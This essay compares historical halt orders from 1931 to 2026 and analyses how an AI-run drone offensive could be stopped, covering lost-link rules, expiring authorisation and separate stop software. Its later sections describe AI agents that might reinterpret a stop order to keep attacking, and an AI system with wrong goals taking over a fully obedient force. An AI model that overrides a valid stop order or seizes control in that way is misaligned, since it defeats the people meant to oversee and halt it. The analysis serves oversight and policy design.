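### Two halts in May 1940

After General Heinz Guderian crossed the Meuse at Sedan, his superiors tried repeatedly to slow him down. On the night of 15 May Ewald von Kleist, whose group of tank corps included Guderian's, wanted him to pause and consolidate. The military history site Weapons and Warfare describes a heated discussion, after which Kleist gave way. Two days later Kleist ordered him to halt, and Guderian asked to be relieved of command.

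General Wilhelm List arrived with a compromise. Guderian would keep his command and his headquarters would stay where it was, but he could carry out a "reconnaissance in force". Guderian had received and understood the order to halt, but he used this exception to resume his advance. By his own account, he laid a telephone wire from his headquarters to a forward command post so that the high command's radio listeners could not overhear his orders.

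A week later, another halt order stopped the tanks outside Dunkirk. By 23 May the Germans were closer to the port than most of the British army, as Defence in Depth's *The Dunkirk evacuation and the German halt order* (2016) points out. The order came that evening. The next day Adolf Hitler visited General Gerd von Rundstedt, whose army group included the tanks. According to *The Halt Order*, Rundstedt recommended holding the armour back, and Hitler agreed.

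The resulting order named Hitler as its source and listed the towns that marked the stopping line. A British Chronology (2014) quotes its last sentence as "The Canal will not be crossed." The order was much harder to reinterpret than Kleist's halt. When the army high command later allowed the tanks to cross the canal, Rundstedt's headquarters did not pass the message on. In at least one breach of the order, an SS regiment crossed the canal to take a hill overlooking its position, and Guderian approved when he found out. But the main force waited until Hitler let it resume on 26 May.

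The Germans also sent the order uncoded, and the British intercepted it. An enemy who learns that an attack has stopped, and on which line, can use the pause. The British used it to strengthen the defences around Dunkirk and evacuate their army.

According to HistoryNet, Guderian later said the halt had a "most disastrous influence" on the course of the war. In an interview with Laurence Rees, the historian Robert Citino warns that surviving German generals blamed Hitler for all their army's problems when he could no longer answer, and the two discuss this halt as an example. Rundstedt's part in the decision supports the warning. Even if the halt was a blunder, it shows that an army used to delegation could stop quickly when the order was clear and came from the top.

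### Sinai, 1956

In 1956, Israel had to be able to call off its attack on Egypt soon after starting it. The government had secretly agreed with Britain and France that Israel would attack first, giving them an excuse to intervene. The military historian Hammel writes that the Israeli attack was due to begin on 29 October and the Anglo-French air assault a day later. Israel opened with a parachute drop of 395 men near the Mitla Pass, far behind Egyptian lines. If Britain and France failed to act, Moshe Dayan, the Israeli chief of staff, planned to present the drop as a raid and bring the men home. He therefore wanted to keep his armour out of the fighting until 31 October.

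General Assaf Simhoni, who led Southern Command, sent the 7th Armoured Brigade into Sinai on 30 October anyway, because he thought the delay wasted a chance of surprise. Dayan was furious, but the brigade was already advancing and he decided to use it instead of recalling it. By then, stopping it would have lost him momentum, and the Egyptians had seen the tanks. Simhoni's initiative had made it harder to pass the operation off as a raid, and so harder to end it early. Israel did not have to end it early, because Britain and France did attack.

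At the Mitla Pass, the paratroopers' commander, Ariel Sharon, asked for permission to advance. According to Weapons and Warfare, the General Staff radioed him to stay where he was, and sent a second message the next morning forbidding any advance. Neither Sharon nor his officers knew that the drop was mainly a pretext. To them, the pass looked empty and their own position exposed. Sharon pressed a visiting staff officer, who allowed him to send a patrol on condition that it avoid serious fighting. Sharon sent a strong force with vehicles, and Egyptian troops hidden in the caves above the road ambushed it. The battle lasted until night and killed 38 Israelis. The paratroopers took the pass and then left it because the army did not need it.

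Sharon's superiors had given him a prohibition without telling him the purpose of the drop, so he could hardly judge why stopping mattered. Secrecy may have been unavoidable, since news of the agreement would have embarrassed all three governments, but mission command relies on officers knowing the purpose of an operation.

In his diary, Dayan praised the paratroopers' courage in a battle that gained nothing. He was angrier that they had called an attack a patrol than that they had disobeyed, and he thought a unit that failed to fight was a worse problem than one that did too much. He was harsher about the campaign as a whole. He had told his commanders to keep moving and not to call for more men or vehicles, and he later wrote that with so much independence the army's "capacity for misadventure" was limitless. Once, an entire brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. According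 to Time's *Books*, a review of the published diary, this frankness about Israeli mistakes outraged many of his countrymen.

A commander who prefers officers who do too much will probably have trouble stopping them. Dayan accepted that risk in Sinai, where the war was short and the enemy was already retreating. His preference would have been much more dangerous if Israel had needed to withdraw.

### Bombing from Washington

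President Lyndon Johnson closely controlled the American bombing of North Vietnam in Operation Rolling Thunder, which ran from March 1965 to the start of November 1968. The military proposed targets, and Johnson and a few advisers approved or rejected them, often over lunch on Tuesdays. Washington also limited when and how often aircraft could attack. An air commander needed permission to strike a new target, such as a railway yard near Hanoi, and could not end the campaign even if he thought it was pointless.

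The last four steps gave Johnson little trouble. He paused the bombing for several days in May 1965 and for 37 days from Christmas Eve that year, and both times the aircraft stopped and later resumed on his order. Aircraft are easier to halt than infantry because they return to base after every mission and do not have to retreat under fire.

An order to stop attacks could mislead the public even when pilots understood it. On 31 March 1968 President Johnson announced that he was stopping attacks on North Vietnam, except in an area near the border where enemy forces threatened allied positions. The next day American aircraft bombed near Thanh Hoa, about 200 miles north of the border zone. The pilots had obeyed their instructions, which allowed attacks up to the 20th parallel, but Johnson had not mentioned that line in his speech. Senators accused him of misleading the public, and he soon moved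 the limit further south. If the North Vietnamese had taken the strikes for deceit, the talks that the order was meant to start might have failed.

The events of December 1966 suggest that close control could have delayed the end of the campaign. A Polish diplomat, Janusz Lewandowski, had been carrying messages that seemed likely to bring American and North Vietnamese officials together in Warsaw. Johnson had approved attacks on targets around Hanoi in November, but bad weather delayed them until early December, while the exchange was under way. The Poles protested, and some of Johnson's advisers wanted to hold back further raids. Johnson let the raids go ahead on 13 and 14 December, and the contact collapsed. Historians still argue about whether Hanoi would have negotiated seriously, but Johnson had the means to stop the raids, since he had authorized the targets himself.

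The weekly routine may have made such failures more likely. When a meeting begins with a list of targets, officials tend to discuss which ones to hit and have less reason to ask whether the bombing is working. Johnson had also approved the campaign's details himself, so ending it meant admitting that his own choices had failed. And he treated pauses in the bombing as offers, so if North Vietnam gave nothing in return, resuming the attacks became the natural response.

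The case against blaming centralized control is stronger, though. The Joint Chiefs of Staff generally wanted heavier bombing and objected to the pauses, so letting them choose the targets would probably have intensified the campaign. Johnson had other reasons to continue, above all his fear of losing South Vietnam and of the political consequences at home. He changed course in 1968, after the Tet offensive had shaken confidence in the war. When he ordered a complete halt to the bombing of North Vietnam from 1 November, it stopped on schedule. Centralized control made each pause easy to carry out, but it also made stopping depend on the judgement of Johnson, who did not want to stop.

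The air war continued after the Americans stopped bombing North Vietnam. They shifted much of their bombing to the supply routes through Laos, and President Richard Nixon resumed large-scale attacks on the North in 1972.

### Manchuria, 1931

In September 1931, Japanese officers in Manchuria, a region of north-eastern China, began an offensive that Japan's cabinet had not authorized. They belonged to the Kwantung Army, which guarded a Japanese-run railway there. On the night of 18 September, they set off an explosion on the line near Mukden, blamed Chinese soldiers, and used the incident as an excuse to attack. The chief planners were two staff officers, Colonel Itagaki Seishirō and Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji.

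Tokyo had heard rumours of a plot and sent Major General Tatekawa Yoshitsugu to restrain the army. Itagaki met him and took him to a restaurant in Mukden, and the attack began before Tatekawa had delivered his message. Tokyo had relied on an envoy to explain what it wanted, as Moltke had relied on Hentsch, but Tatekawa sympathized with the plotters. He did not want to deliver the message and seems to have let the delay happen.

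The next day the cabinet decided to keep the fighting from spreading. Two days after that, the Japanese commander in Korea sent troops across the border without the emperor's approval, which the law required. The cabinet accepted the move and agreed to pay for it. From then on, officers in Manchuria had good reason to expect that the government would approve whatever they had already done.

The seizure met none of the conditions for disciplined initiative that Sonnenberger draws from German practice. The officers manufactured the change in the situation rather than responding to one. They could have asked for orders by telegraph, but did not because they expected to dislike the reply. They also knew that the cabinet would not have ordered the attack. The seizure resembled disciplined initiative only on the surface, in that junior officers saw an opportunity, acted without orders and claimed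 to serve a larger national purpose. Japanese military training, which owed much to German models, also encouraged officers to act on their own judgement.

Manchuria was therefore a breakdown of mission command, and it was more dangerous than a simple mutiny because the officers could describe their actions in the terms of mission command. Some of the army's leaders in Tokyo also sympathized with them. An officer might have thought himself loyal if he believed that his real superiors were the generals who quietly agreed with him rather than the ministers who publicly disagreed.

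Tokyo could still stop the army, but only while leaders there were willing to insist. When the army advanced towards the city of Jinzhou in late November, General Kanaya Hanzō, chief of the general staff, repeatedly ordered it back. He used authority that the emperor had delegated to him, which left the field commander less room to argue than a cabinet policy had, and the troops withdrew. But the cabinet fell in December, its successor was more willing to accept an advance, and the army occupied Jinzhou in early January 1932.

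### Iran's instructions issued in advance

In 2026 Iran's commanders were prepared to fight on without their leaders. American and Israeli strikes that began on 28 February killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, the head of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and many other senior figures. Iran was retaliating, so its campaign was not an offensive in the same sense as Germany's in 1914, but it is relevant here because Iranian commanders had reportedly given instructions in advance to units they might later be unable to reach.

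Iran's preparations are well documented. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* reports that each of Iran's 31 provinces has its own Guards headquarters and chain of command, an arrangement that dates from about 2009. A Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post found that the Guards had delegated authority far down the ranks before the attack. An Iranian deputy defence minister said that each commander had named successors across three ranks. CAPSS (2026), an Indian military think tank, says analysts have compared Iran's approach to Auftragstaktik.

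There is much less evidence that units chose their own targets. It comes largely from Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi, who said on 1 March that the units were "independent and somehow isolated" and following general instructions given in advance. He was answering questions about attacks on Oman, which had recently mediated for Iran. Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) cautions that his remarks could also have been an excuse to calm the Gulf states. An analyst quoted by RFE/RL thought the scale of the barrages implied that central command was still working. According to RUSI's *Military briefing* (2026), local commanders still need some network, perhaps field telephones or messengers.

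Iran's leaders tried twice to stop the firing. On 6 March the three-man interim council that had replaced Khamenei told the armed forces to stop attacking neighbouring countries unless an attack on Iran came from their territory. *Iran's President says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks* (Harisi, 2026) reports dozens of attacks by the next day, including three attempts on one Saudi oilfield. The order may have arrived late. Units may have ignored it, or decided that the exception covered them, which was easy to argue because there were American bases in the Gulf. The council may also have lacked authority over the Guards, who answered only to the supreme leader, a post that was vacant on 6 March.

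The second attempt came with the ceasefire of 7 April. About two hours after the American announcement, state television broadcast an order from Khamenei's son Mojtaba, by then supreme leader, that all units stop firing, according to Iran International's *Iran's supreme leader orders all military units to cease fire* (2026). Iran had warned that word would take time to reach its forces. In *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion*, Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues (2026) count 155 missiles and drones that Iran fired on 8 April after the ceasefire took effect, and 14 drones on 9 April, a fall of 91 per cent.

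Slow communications are only one possible explanation for that pattern. Cicurel and colleagues suspect a mixture of damaged command links and deliberate pressure on the talks. The Soufan Center's *An Already Tenuous Ceasefire in Iran Hovers on the Verge of Collapse* (2026) raises the possibility that some Guards cells disagreed with the deal. ACLED's *Middle East Overview* (2026) describes the attacks on Gulf states that morning as a response to the bombing of an Iranian refinery. Israel had also carried out further strikes before it paused. On the American side, TWZ's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) reports that at least one B-52 bomber returned to its base in England with its weapons still under its wings.

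Most of the later evidence suggests that local units were not uncontrollable. Israel and Iran did not trade fire again until June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel and Iran appear to pause strikes after trading fire* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* (2026) cites a report that the Guards' commander, Ahmad Vahidi, had advocated striking Israel that month. It also cites opposition media reports that President Masoud Pezeshkian had blamed Vahidi and another top general for escalating attacks on the Gulf "unilaterally". Iran International, also an opposition outlet, cites anonymous sources in reporting a similar quarrel. If these accounts are right, senior officers whom the president could not control ordered some of the fire that looked like local initiative.

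Iran delegated authority in advance, its leaders twice ordered a halt, and attacks continued after both orders. Nobody has shown publicly which attacks local commanders launched on their own. The contrast between March and April suggests that the authority of whoever gave the order mattered, but the April order was also broader and came when the Americans were stopping too.

By August, after the war against the United States had resumed, Iran was merging its two top military headquarters. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Iran's leaders wanted faster and better coordinated decisions. They had apparently concluded that their units still needed central command, even though the units could survive without it.

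### Exceptions, authority and reward

Several of these halts failed through permissions that were meant to be small.

| Attempt to stop | Source of the order | Room left to continue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guderian, 17 May 1940 | His immediate superiors | "Reconnaissance in force" | He resumed his advance |
| Dunkirk, 24 May 1940 | Hitler | Almost none | The main force waited two days |
| Mitla Pass, 1956 | General Staff | A patrol | A day-long battle |
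| Manchuria, September 1931 | Cabinet | A policy, not a direct order | The offensive grew |
| Jinzhou, November 1931 | Chief of staff, with the emperor's authority | Little | The army withdrew for about a month |
| Iran, March 2026 | Interim council | Attacks launched from a neighbour's territory | Dozens more attacks |
| Iran, April 2026 | Supreme leader | None stated | Fire fell sharply after a day |

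The halt orders that were obeyed came from someone whose authority the recipients accepted, and left them little to interpret. A good mission order is almost the opposite, since it leaves the method open. Even an army that delegates widely during an attack may need a rigid order to halt, because an officer who wants to go on will look for an interpretation that lets him. But troops forbidden to move at all may be stuck under enemy guns, which is why commanders make exceptions.

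Delegation gives subordinate officers the power to stop an offensive as well as the power to continue it. Bülow halted an army without permission. Rolling Thunder was controlled centrally, and no pilot over Hanoi could have suspended it. Delegation's effect therefore depends on whether officers are inclined to attack or to stop. Guderian, Sharon and the Kwantung Army's planners were inclined to attack, as were the senior German commanders in Marco Sigg's study. Armies select and promote officers for this inclination.

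Armies tend to forgive officers who exceed their orders. Guderian rose to colonel general within two months of the Dunkirk halt. Ishiwara was promoted after acting without Tokyo's approval in Manchuria in 1931. By 1936 he was on the general staff in Tokyo, trying to stop Kwantung Army officers from meddling in Inner Mongolia. One of them, Mutō Akira, reportedly replied that they were only following the example he had set in 1931.

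## What would make an AI-run offensive easier or harder to stop

An army that promotes aggressive officers can't easily make them more willing to stop. It has more control over machines, because whoever programs a drone decides whether it keeps attacking after it loses contact, and every copy follows the same rule. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, argues that as AI systems become more autonomous, people influence them mainly through design, programming and authorization, and less at the moment of action. Engineers and commanders may therefore largely determine, before a preset offensive begins, whether anyone can stop it.

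### One switch or 200 subordinates

Suppose a government attacks with 200 units, each made up of a few drones and the software that directs them. Under centralized control, a system at headquarters assigns the targets. The government could instead delegate by giving each unit's AI agent the purpose, area and limits of the attack and letting it choose targets.

Centralized control lets the government stop the whole offensive from one place. Once headquarters stops sending targets, a unit that finishes its current task has nothing left to do. It doesn't have to interpret the stop order or weigh it against the mission. This makes belief and obedience, two of the five steps a stop order must get through, much easier.

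This advantage depends on how many targets headquarters sends in advance. A unit that receives one target at a time runs out of targets soon after the link fails. A unit carrying three days' targets in memory could keep striking for three days, and nobody could call it back. An army that expects jamming has good reason to load the longer list. The advantage also depends on having a leader who is willing to stop. If the leader isn't, subordinates may have no way to halt the campaign, as when Lyndon Johnson controlled the bombing of North Vietnam.

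A delegated agent might stop when its attack no longer made sense, even if headquarters had been destroyed. Davidovic writes that agents built on language models can halt themselves on their own initiative. They can also recognize that a communications blackout has made some of their smaller goals pointless, she adds, and restructure or replace those goals. In the Hill 60 example, an agent that saw the battalion withdrawing could stop attacking the road without waiting for an order.

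An agent's ability to replace goals could also keep an unwanted offensive going. Davidovic gives the example of an agent told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". It creates smaller goals for surveillance, identifying threats and interception, and reorders them when an unknown aircraft appears on radar. The instruction has no end point. If the government ordered an end to its attacks but left this goal in force, the agent might conclude that the order covered something else and that it still had to bomb an airfield outside the sector, even if it was not hostile to the order.

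Letting units abandon an attack early is useful, but it can't replace a stop order, because governments often have reasons for stopping that no unit is aware of. An AI agent over the front would have no information about secret talks, just as Ariel Sharon at the Mitla Pass did not know that his parachute drop was mainly a pretext.

### How many units miss the order

Suppose each of the 200 units has a 5% chance of missing the stop order, independently of the others. On average, ten units continue, and the number is usually between 4 and 16. The chance that all 200 stop is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If all the units depend on one channel with the same failure rate, the average is still ten, but either all 200 stop or all 200 continue. An army could also send the order through ten relays that fail independently, each serving 20 units.

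| How the order travels | Average number of units that continue | Chance that every unit stops | Chance that no unit stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 separate links | 10 | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| Ten relays with 20 units each | 10 | 60% | Practically zero |
| One shared channel | 10 | 95% | 5% |

The government should prefer the shared channel if a single attack would destroy the ceasefire, since separate links would almost certainly leave at least one unit fighting. Separate links are safer if the ceasefire can survive some stray fire but not a continued offensive. The April 2026 ceasefire with Iran, for example, survived 155 missiles and drones on its first day. The relays are a reasonable compromise, with only about a 1 per cent chance that more than 40 units keep fighting.

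Repeating the order to stop helps if units miss it by chance, for instance while flying through a valley. If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of failing to reach a unit, the unit has a 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, chance of missing three attempts, and the chance that all 200 units stop rises to about 98 per cent. But a unit with a destroyed receiver will miss every attempt.

The number of links is also a poor guide to whether the agents will understand the order. If all 200 run the same model, they might all misread it in the same way, so a delegated force can have a single point of failure even without a central controller.

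### What each hour of delay costs

By Central Command's count, American forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. That is about 14 an hour, so a stop order that took six hours to take effect would have allowed about 86 more strikes. On the first day, when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets, the same delay would have allowed about 250.

The delay includes the time needed to decide, send the order, check it and break off. AI can shorten some of these steps, but it won't necessarily help ministers agree. If software doubled the pace to 28 strikes an hour, the government would have to finish the whole process in three hours to keep the number of extra strikes at 86.

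Tempo also changes the comparison between the shared channel and separate links. If the 200 units split the average rate of fire equally, ten strays on separate links would carry out about 17 strikes in a day, while all 200 would carry out about 342 if the shared channel failed. The expected number is the same because the shared channel fails only one time in twenty, but the enemy might mistake 342 strikes after an announced halt for deception.

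A government could pause the offensive while it decides whether to end it. If ministers met for six hours, a pause at the start would prevent about 86 strikes that they might later regret. Generals would object that the enemy can use a pause to recover, as the British did at Dunkirk. Their objection is stronger when ground troops are exposed than when an air force is bombing depots that can't move.

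### What a machine does when nobody answers

A lost-link rule determines whether silence means stop or continue. Human armed forces have used both rules, for different purposes.

The US Navy uses "command by negation" to defend its fleets. The officer in overall tactical command delegates tasks such as air defence to subordinate commanders, who keep him informed and act on their own judgement unless he forbids it. This suits a fleet under missile attack, which might have only minutes to respond and could lose ships while waiting for permission.

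American nuclear bombers followed the opposite rule in the Cold War. From the late 1950s, Strategic Air Command could send them towards the Soviet Union on warning of an attack, before anyone had decided to go to war. The crews flew to a set point and turned back unless they received an authenticated order to go on. The Air Force first called this "fail safe" and later "positive control". A bomber with a broken radio would therefore return home, but an enemy who blocked the order could also prevent a real attack.

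The choice can be written as a simple comparison. Let *P* be the probability that the commander has called off the attack, given that the unit has heard nothing. Let *H* be the harm from continuing an attack he no longer wants, and *L* the loss from stopping one he still wants. Silence should mean stop if

P × H > (1 − P) × L.

For the bombers, *H* was so large that even a tiny *P* was enough to justify stopping. For a drone that is only photographing roads, *H* is small and continuing makes sense. An armed drone falls between these cases, and *P* grows the longer it is out of contact. If *H* is ten times *L* and there is a 1 per cent chance in each hour that the commander calls off the attack, the drone should stop after about nine and a half hours without contact.

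| Rule when the link fails | If headquarters wants to stop | If headquarters wants to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | The attack goes on until the unit runs out of targets or weapons | Jamming has little effect |
| Finish the current task and return | The attack ends after one task | The enemy can end it by jamming |
| Continue until a set time | The attack ends at that time | The unit can outlast short periods of jamming |
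| Stop at once | The attack ends immediately | The enemy can end it almost immediately |

Command by negation works poorly for a machine that may lose its link, because the superior can't forbid anything while the link is down. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that autonomy is most valuable where communications fail, and that a human fail-safe is "structurally absent" there. ARI wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force.

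Drones that fly back towards their operator after completing their stored tasks, as Matthew Corbett's imagined reconnaissance drones do, give a stop order another chance to arrive. A link that is harder to jam would help more. The Modern War Institute describes drones in Ukraine that have one, a fibre-optic cable tethering them to their operators. The cable works only within its own length, so it can't control an offensive deep in enemy territory.

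### Authority that expires

An army can avoid relying on a stop order by giving its units permission to attack only for a limited time. Suppose all 200 units need a new authorization every six hours. The government can then stop the offensive by not renewing the authorization. If it decides to stop at a random moment, the units would continue for three hours on average and six at most. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, they would carry out about 43 more strikes in three hours and about 86 in six, even if the government couldn't reach any of them.

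But the enemy can also stop the offensive by blocking renewals for six hours. A 24-hour limit would be harder to exploit, but would allow up to 342 unwanted strikes. The army could set different limits for different actions, perhaps letting a unit keep watching a road for a day but attack for only two hours without renewal. Each unit would also need a reliable clock that the enemy could not reset with a false time signal.

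Expiry also means that somebody has to take responsibility for continuing the offensive, rather than for halting it. This may not restrain leaders much, because renewal can become routine, as approving the next list of targets did during the bombing of North Vietnam. Renewal is more useful if officials must state what the offensive has yet to achieve, and useless if software renews the permission automatically.

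If the authorization for an AI-run offensive expires unless it is renewed, a determined leader will keep renewing it. Expiry can restrain him only if someone else must also agree to the renewal, such as a minister outside the military chain of command. The offensive would be easier to stop if both had to agree to continue it and either could halt it. However, this would also let one frightened or disloyal official halt a necessary operation, which many governments would reject.

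### Whether the mission can outrank the stop order

A good subordinate uses judgement about orders that no longer fit the situation, so B Company's captain could ignore a halt order just below the crest. An AI agent trained to serve its commander's larger intent might reason the same way, and it could do so in 200 places at once.

Engineers could take the decision to stop away from the agent by putting the stop function in separate, simpler software that controls the weapons. When a valid stop order arrived, this software would block new attacks whatever the agent concluded. The agent could still plan, navigate and report its objections. The army would benefit from the agent's initiative in carrying out the attack without relying on its interpretation of the stop order.

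Ordering every unit to shut down is not always safe. Drones may be protecting soldiers who are withdrawing, and a drone that cuts its engine over a town will fall on it. The army would probably need several stop orders, such as one that forbids new attacks, one that also breaks off current attacks, and one that brings the units home. Any exception for self-defence should be narrow, such as one only for incoming missiles, to leave the agent less to interpret. An agent allowed to strike whatever threatens it might treat every enemy radar as a threat, much as Heinz Guderian treated permission for a "reconnaissance in force" as permission to advance.

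The weapons software must also distinguish a genuine stop order from a forged one. If it accepts any message saying "stop", the enemy can halt the force with a forgery. If its checks are too strict, it may reject a genuine order because the code is damaged or the commander has been replaced. An army can reasonably require less proof for an order to stop than for an order to attack when a false halt would do less harm than an unwanted strike, which would not be the case for drones defending a city.

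### Actions nobody can take back

An offensive is easier to stop if its early steps are reversible. Commanders can call back a bomber in flight or drones watching a road, but they can't recall a launched ballistic missile or undo an ambush. Planners could require a new human decision just before each irreversible step and let the software run the steps in between.

Attackers often want the reverse order, because surprise makes the first strike the most effective. The war on Iran, for instance, began with strikes that killed the country's leaders. Such killings are irreversible, and they may also remove the people who could order their forces to stop and be obeyed.

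Mines are an extreme case because they stay active even after everyone who ordered them laid wants them stopped. Some switch themselves off after a set period, which is a simple form of expiring authority. A preset offensive could create a similar problem if its agents laid mines or left armed drones waiting on the ground. A government that counted only the aircraft returning to base might think the attack had stopped while some of these weapons were still active.

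### What American policy requires

The main American rule on ending an attack is in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Weapons must complete their engagements within time, area and other limits that match their commanders' and operators' intentions. A weapon that can't do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A weapon with no working link can't obtain input, so it has to stop once it passes its limits.

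This resembles expiring authority, except that the directive sets no maximum. A commander could authorize attacks for ten minutes over one valley or for a month along a whole front. In the second case, a weapon that lost contact with its commanders could keep attacking for weeks and still comply with the directive, even while its government tried to end the war.

The rule also applies to individual engagements, not whole offensives, so a drone might finish each attack within its limits and then begin another. The Department of Defense separately requires clear procedures for switching functions off, and the ability to deactivate deployed systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". A preset offensive that worked as designed would show no unintended behaviour, even if the government had changed its mind about the war.

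Under the directive, operator-supervised autonomous weapons must let a person end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but not every autonomous weapon has to be operator-supervised. The directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles from a senior review. Most other autonomous weapons that use lethal force need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Those officials must check, among other things, that the design follows the rule on terminating engagements. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", but the general policy on terminating engagements still applies.

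The directive is under revision. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) says that a presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and called for yearly reviews to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. On 24 July, Just Security described the update as still pending. The termination rule quoted above is from the 2023 version and may change.

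Several proposals would extend the directive beyond individual weapons. This matters because the software that assigns the next target may do more to keep an offensive going than any drone. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon cover mission planning too. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole process that leads to a strike as a weapon system. Under either approach, officials could require a stop order to clear the list of future targets as well as halt the attacks in progress.

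Written rules may have limited effect. Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy limit them to semi-autonomous use. An army under pressure could therefore let these weapons run fully autonomously without building anything new. A congressional watchdog found in October that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

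### Obedient machines and officers who refuse

The design choices above make it easier for a government to stop its own forces. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, published in October by the research organization Forethought, Torges (2026) worries more about the person giving the orders. He starts with how an instruction to take an island passes down the ranks and becomes thousands of smaller orders, such as where to steer each ship. Because people carry out each stage, they can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful.

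Machines can replace these people one level at a time. Drones that accompany a piloted aircraft replace pilots who might have hesitated. A lead drone that directs a swarm then replaces the officer who coordinated the aircraft. If armies keep replacing people at higher levels, one person could eventually control a force that carries out every order. Torges assumes the machines are perfectly loyal, and argues that the danger rises well before this end point, as fewer people or systems control a decisive share of the force. A hacker, a leader planning a coup or an AI system with the wrong goals would have fewer people or systems to take over, and nobody below them to object.

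A preset offensive carried out with perfect obedience is very easy to stop if the leader wants to stop it and very hard to stop if he doesn't. Perfect obedience also removes the people who might tell him that the plan has failed.

Human refusal is a weak safeguard, though, because it is rare. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland offered to excuse men who did not feel able to shoot Jewish civilians. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted immediately, although others dropped out later. Refusal can still matter when an operation depends on the people who refuse. In August 1991 members of the elite Soviet unit Alpha refused to storm the Russian parliament building, which helped defeat a coup. Leaders may also avoid giving orders they expect soldiers to reject, and a count of refusals would not include those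 cases.

The other difficulty is that officers who can refuse an order to attack can also refuse an order to stop. Suppose an order passes through five officers, each with a 5 per cent chance of refusing or delaying it. The chance that at least one does so is about 23 per cent, whether the order is to attack or to stop. The Kwantung Army's officers in Manchuria used their independence to continue an offensive that the cabinet wanted to contain. Replacing them with obedient machines would have helped the cabinet if the machines had obeyed it rather than the army.

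Designers could in principle make this independence one-sided in machines. An agent could be able to refuse to begin or continue an attack, for example because a target was plainly unlawful, but not to refuse a valid order to stop. An army can't train officers to follow such a precise rule. The design would still carry risks, since an enemy could try to trick agents into refusing lawful attacks, and a halt might leave friendly troops exposed.

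Torges draws on nuclear command for three kinds of protection. Armies can authenticate orders, limit how much of the force any one system can reach, and check the leader's own orders by requiring a second person's consent or allowing refusal on narrow grounds. He expects commanders to welcome the first two, which protect their control, but to resist checks on themselves. This resistance is probably the greatest obstacle to restraining a determined leader, because he would normally have to approve the system that restrains him.

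Limiting the reach of each system also conflicts with being able to stop everything from one place. An army could reduce this conflict by letting many commanders each direct attacks by part of the force, while using one stop signal that reaches every unit. A hacker who captured that signal could halt the force but not turn it against new targets.

Vincent reports that the US military's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach an initial capability by October 2027. The command could give every service the same tested rule for what systems do when they lose contact with their operators, but a flaw in that rule would affect every service. Small Wars Journal notes that the June memorandum seeks contracts that prevent AI companies from disabling mission-critical systems without federal approval. Such contracts would protect a lawful operation from a company's interference, but they would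 also remove one more party that could refuse to continue.

### What Washington and Beijing said

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed human control of military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the American account, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave CNBC on 20 November. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent's further condition that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Catherine Thorbecke reported that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

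Voice of America reported that Bessent's version of the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Bessent's condition does not specify which actions count as major, and a human decision to launch an offensive could satisfy it even if nobody could recall the machines afterwards.

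Hepworth and colleagues argue that the word "control" implies close direction of machines with little autonomy, and they prefer to speak of human command. They note that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A commander who had only stated his intent before launch might claim to satisfy the newer wording.

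A written agreement would be more useful if it covered how attacks stop as well as how they start. Each country could promise that its armed machines will stop attacking after a set period without contact, and the two could agree on a way to warn each other about units they can't reach. Neither could easily verify the other's software, and both would worry about revealing how long an enemy would have to jam their machines to make them stop. The warning procedure would be easier to accept because it could help both sides recognize a stray attack after a ceasefire without disclosing the rule that caused it.
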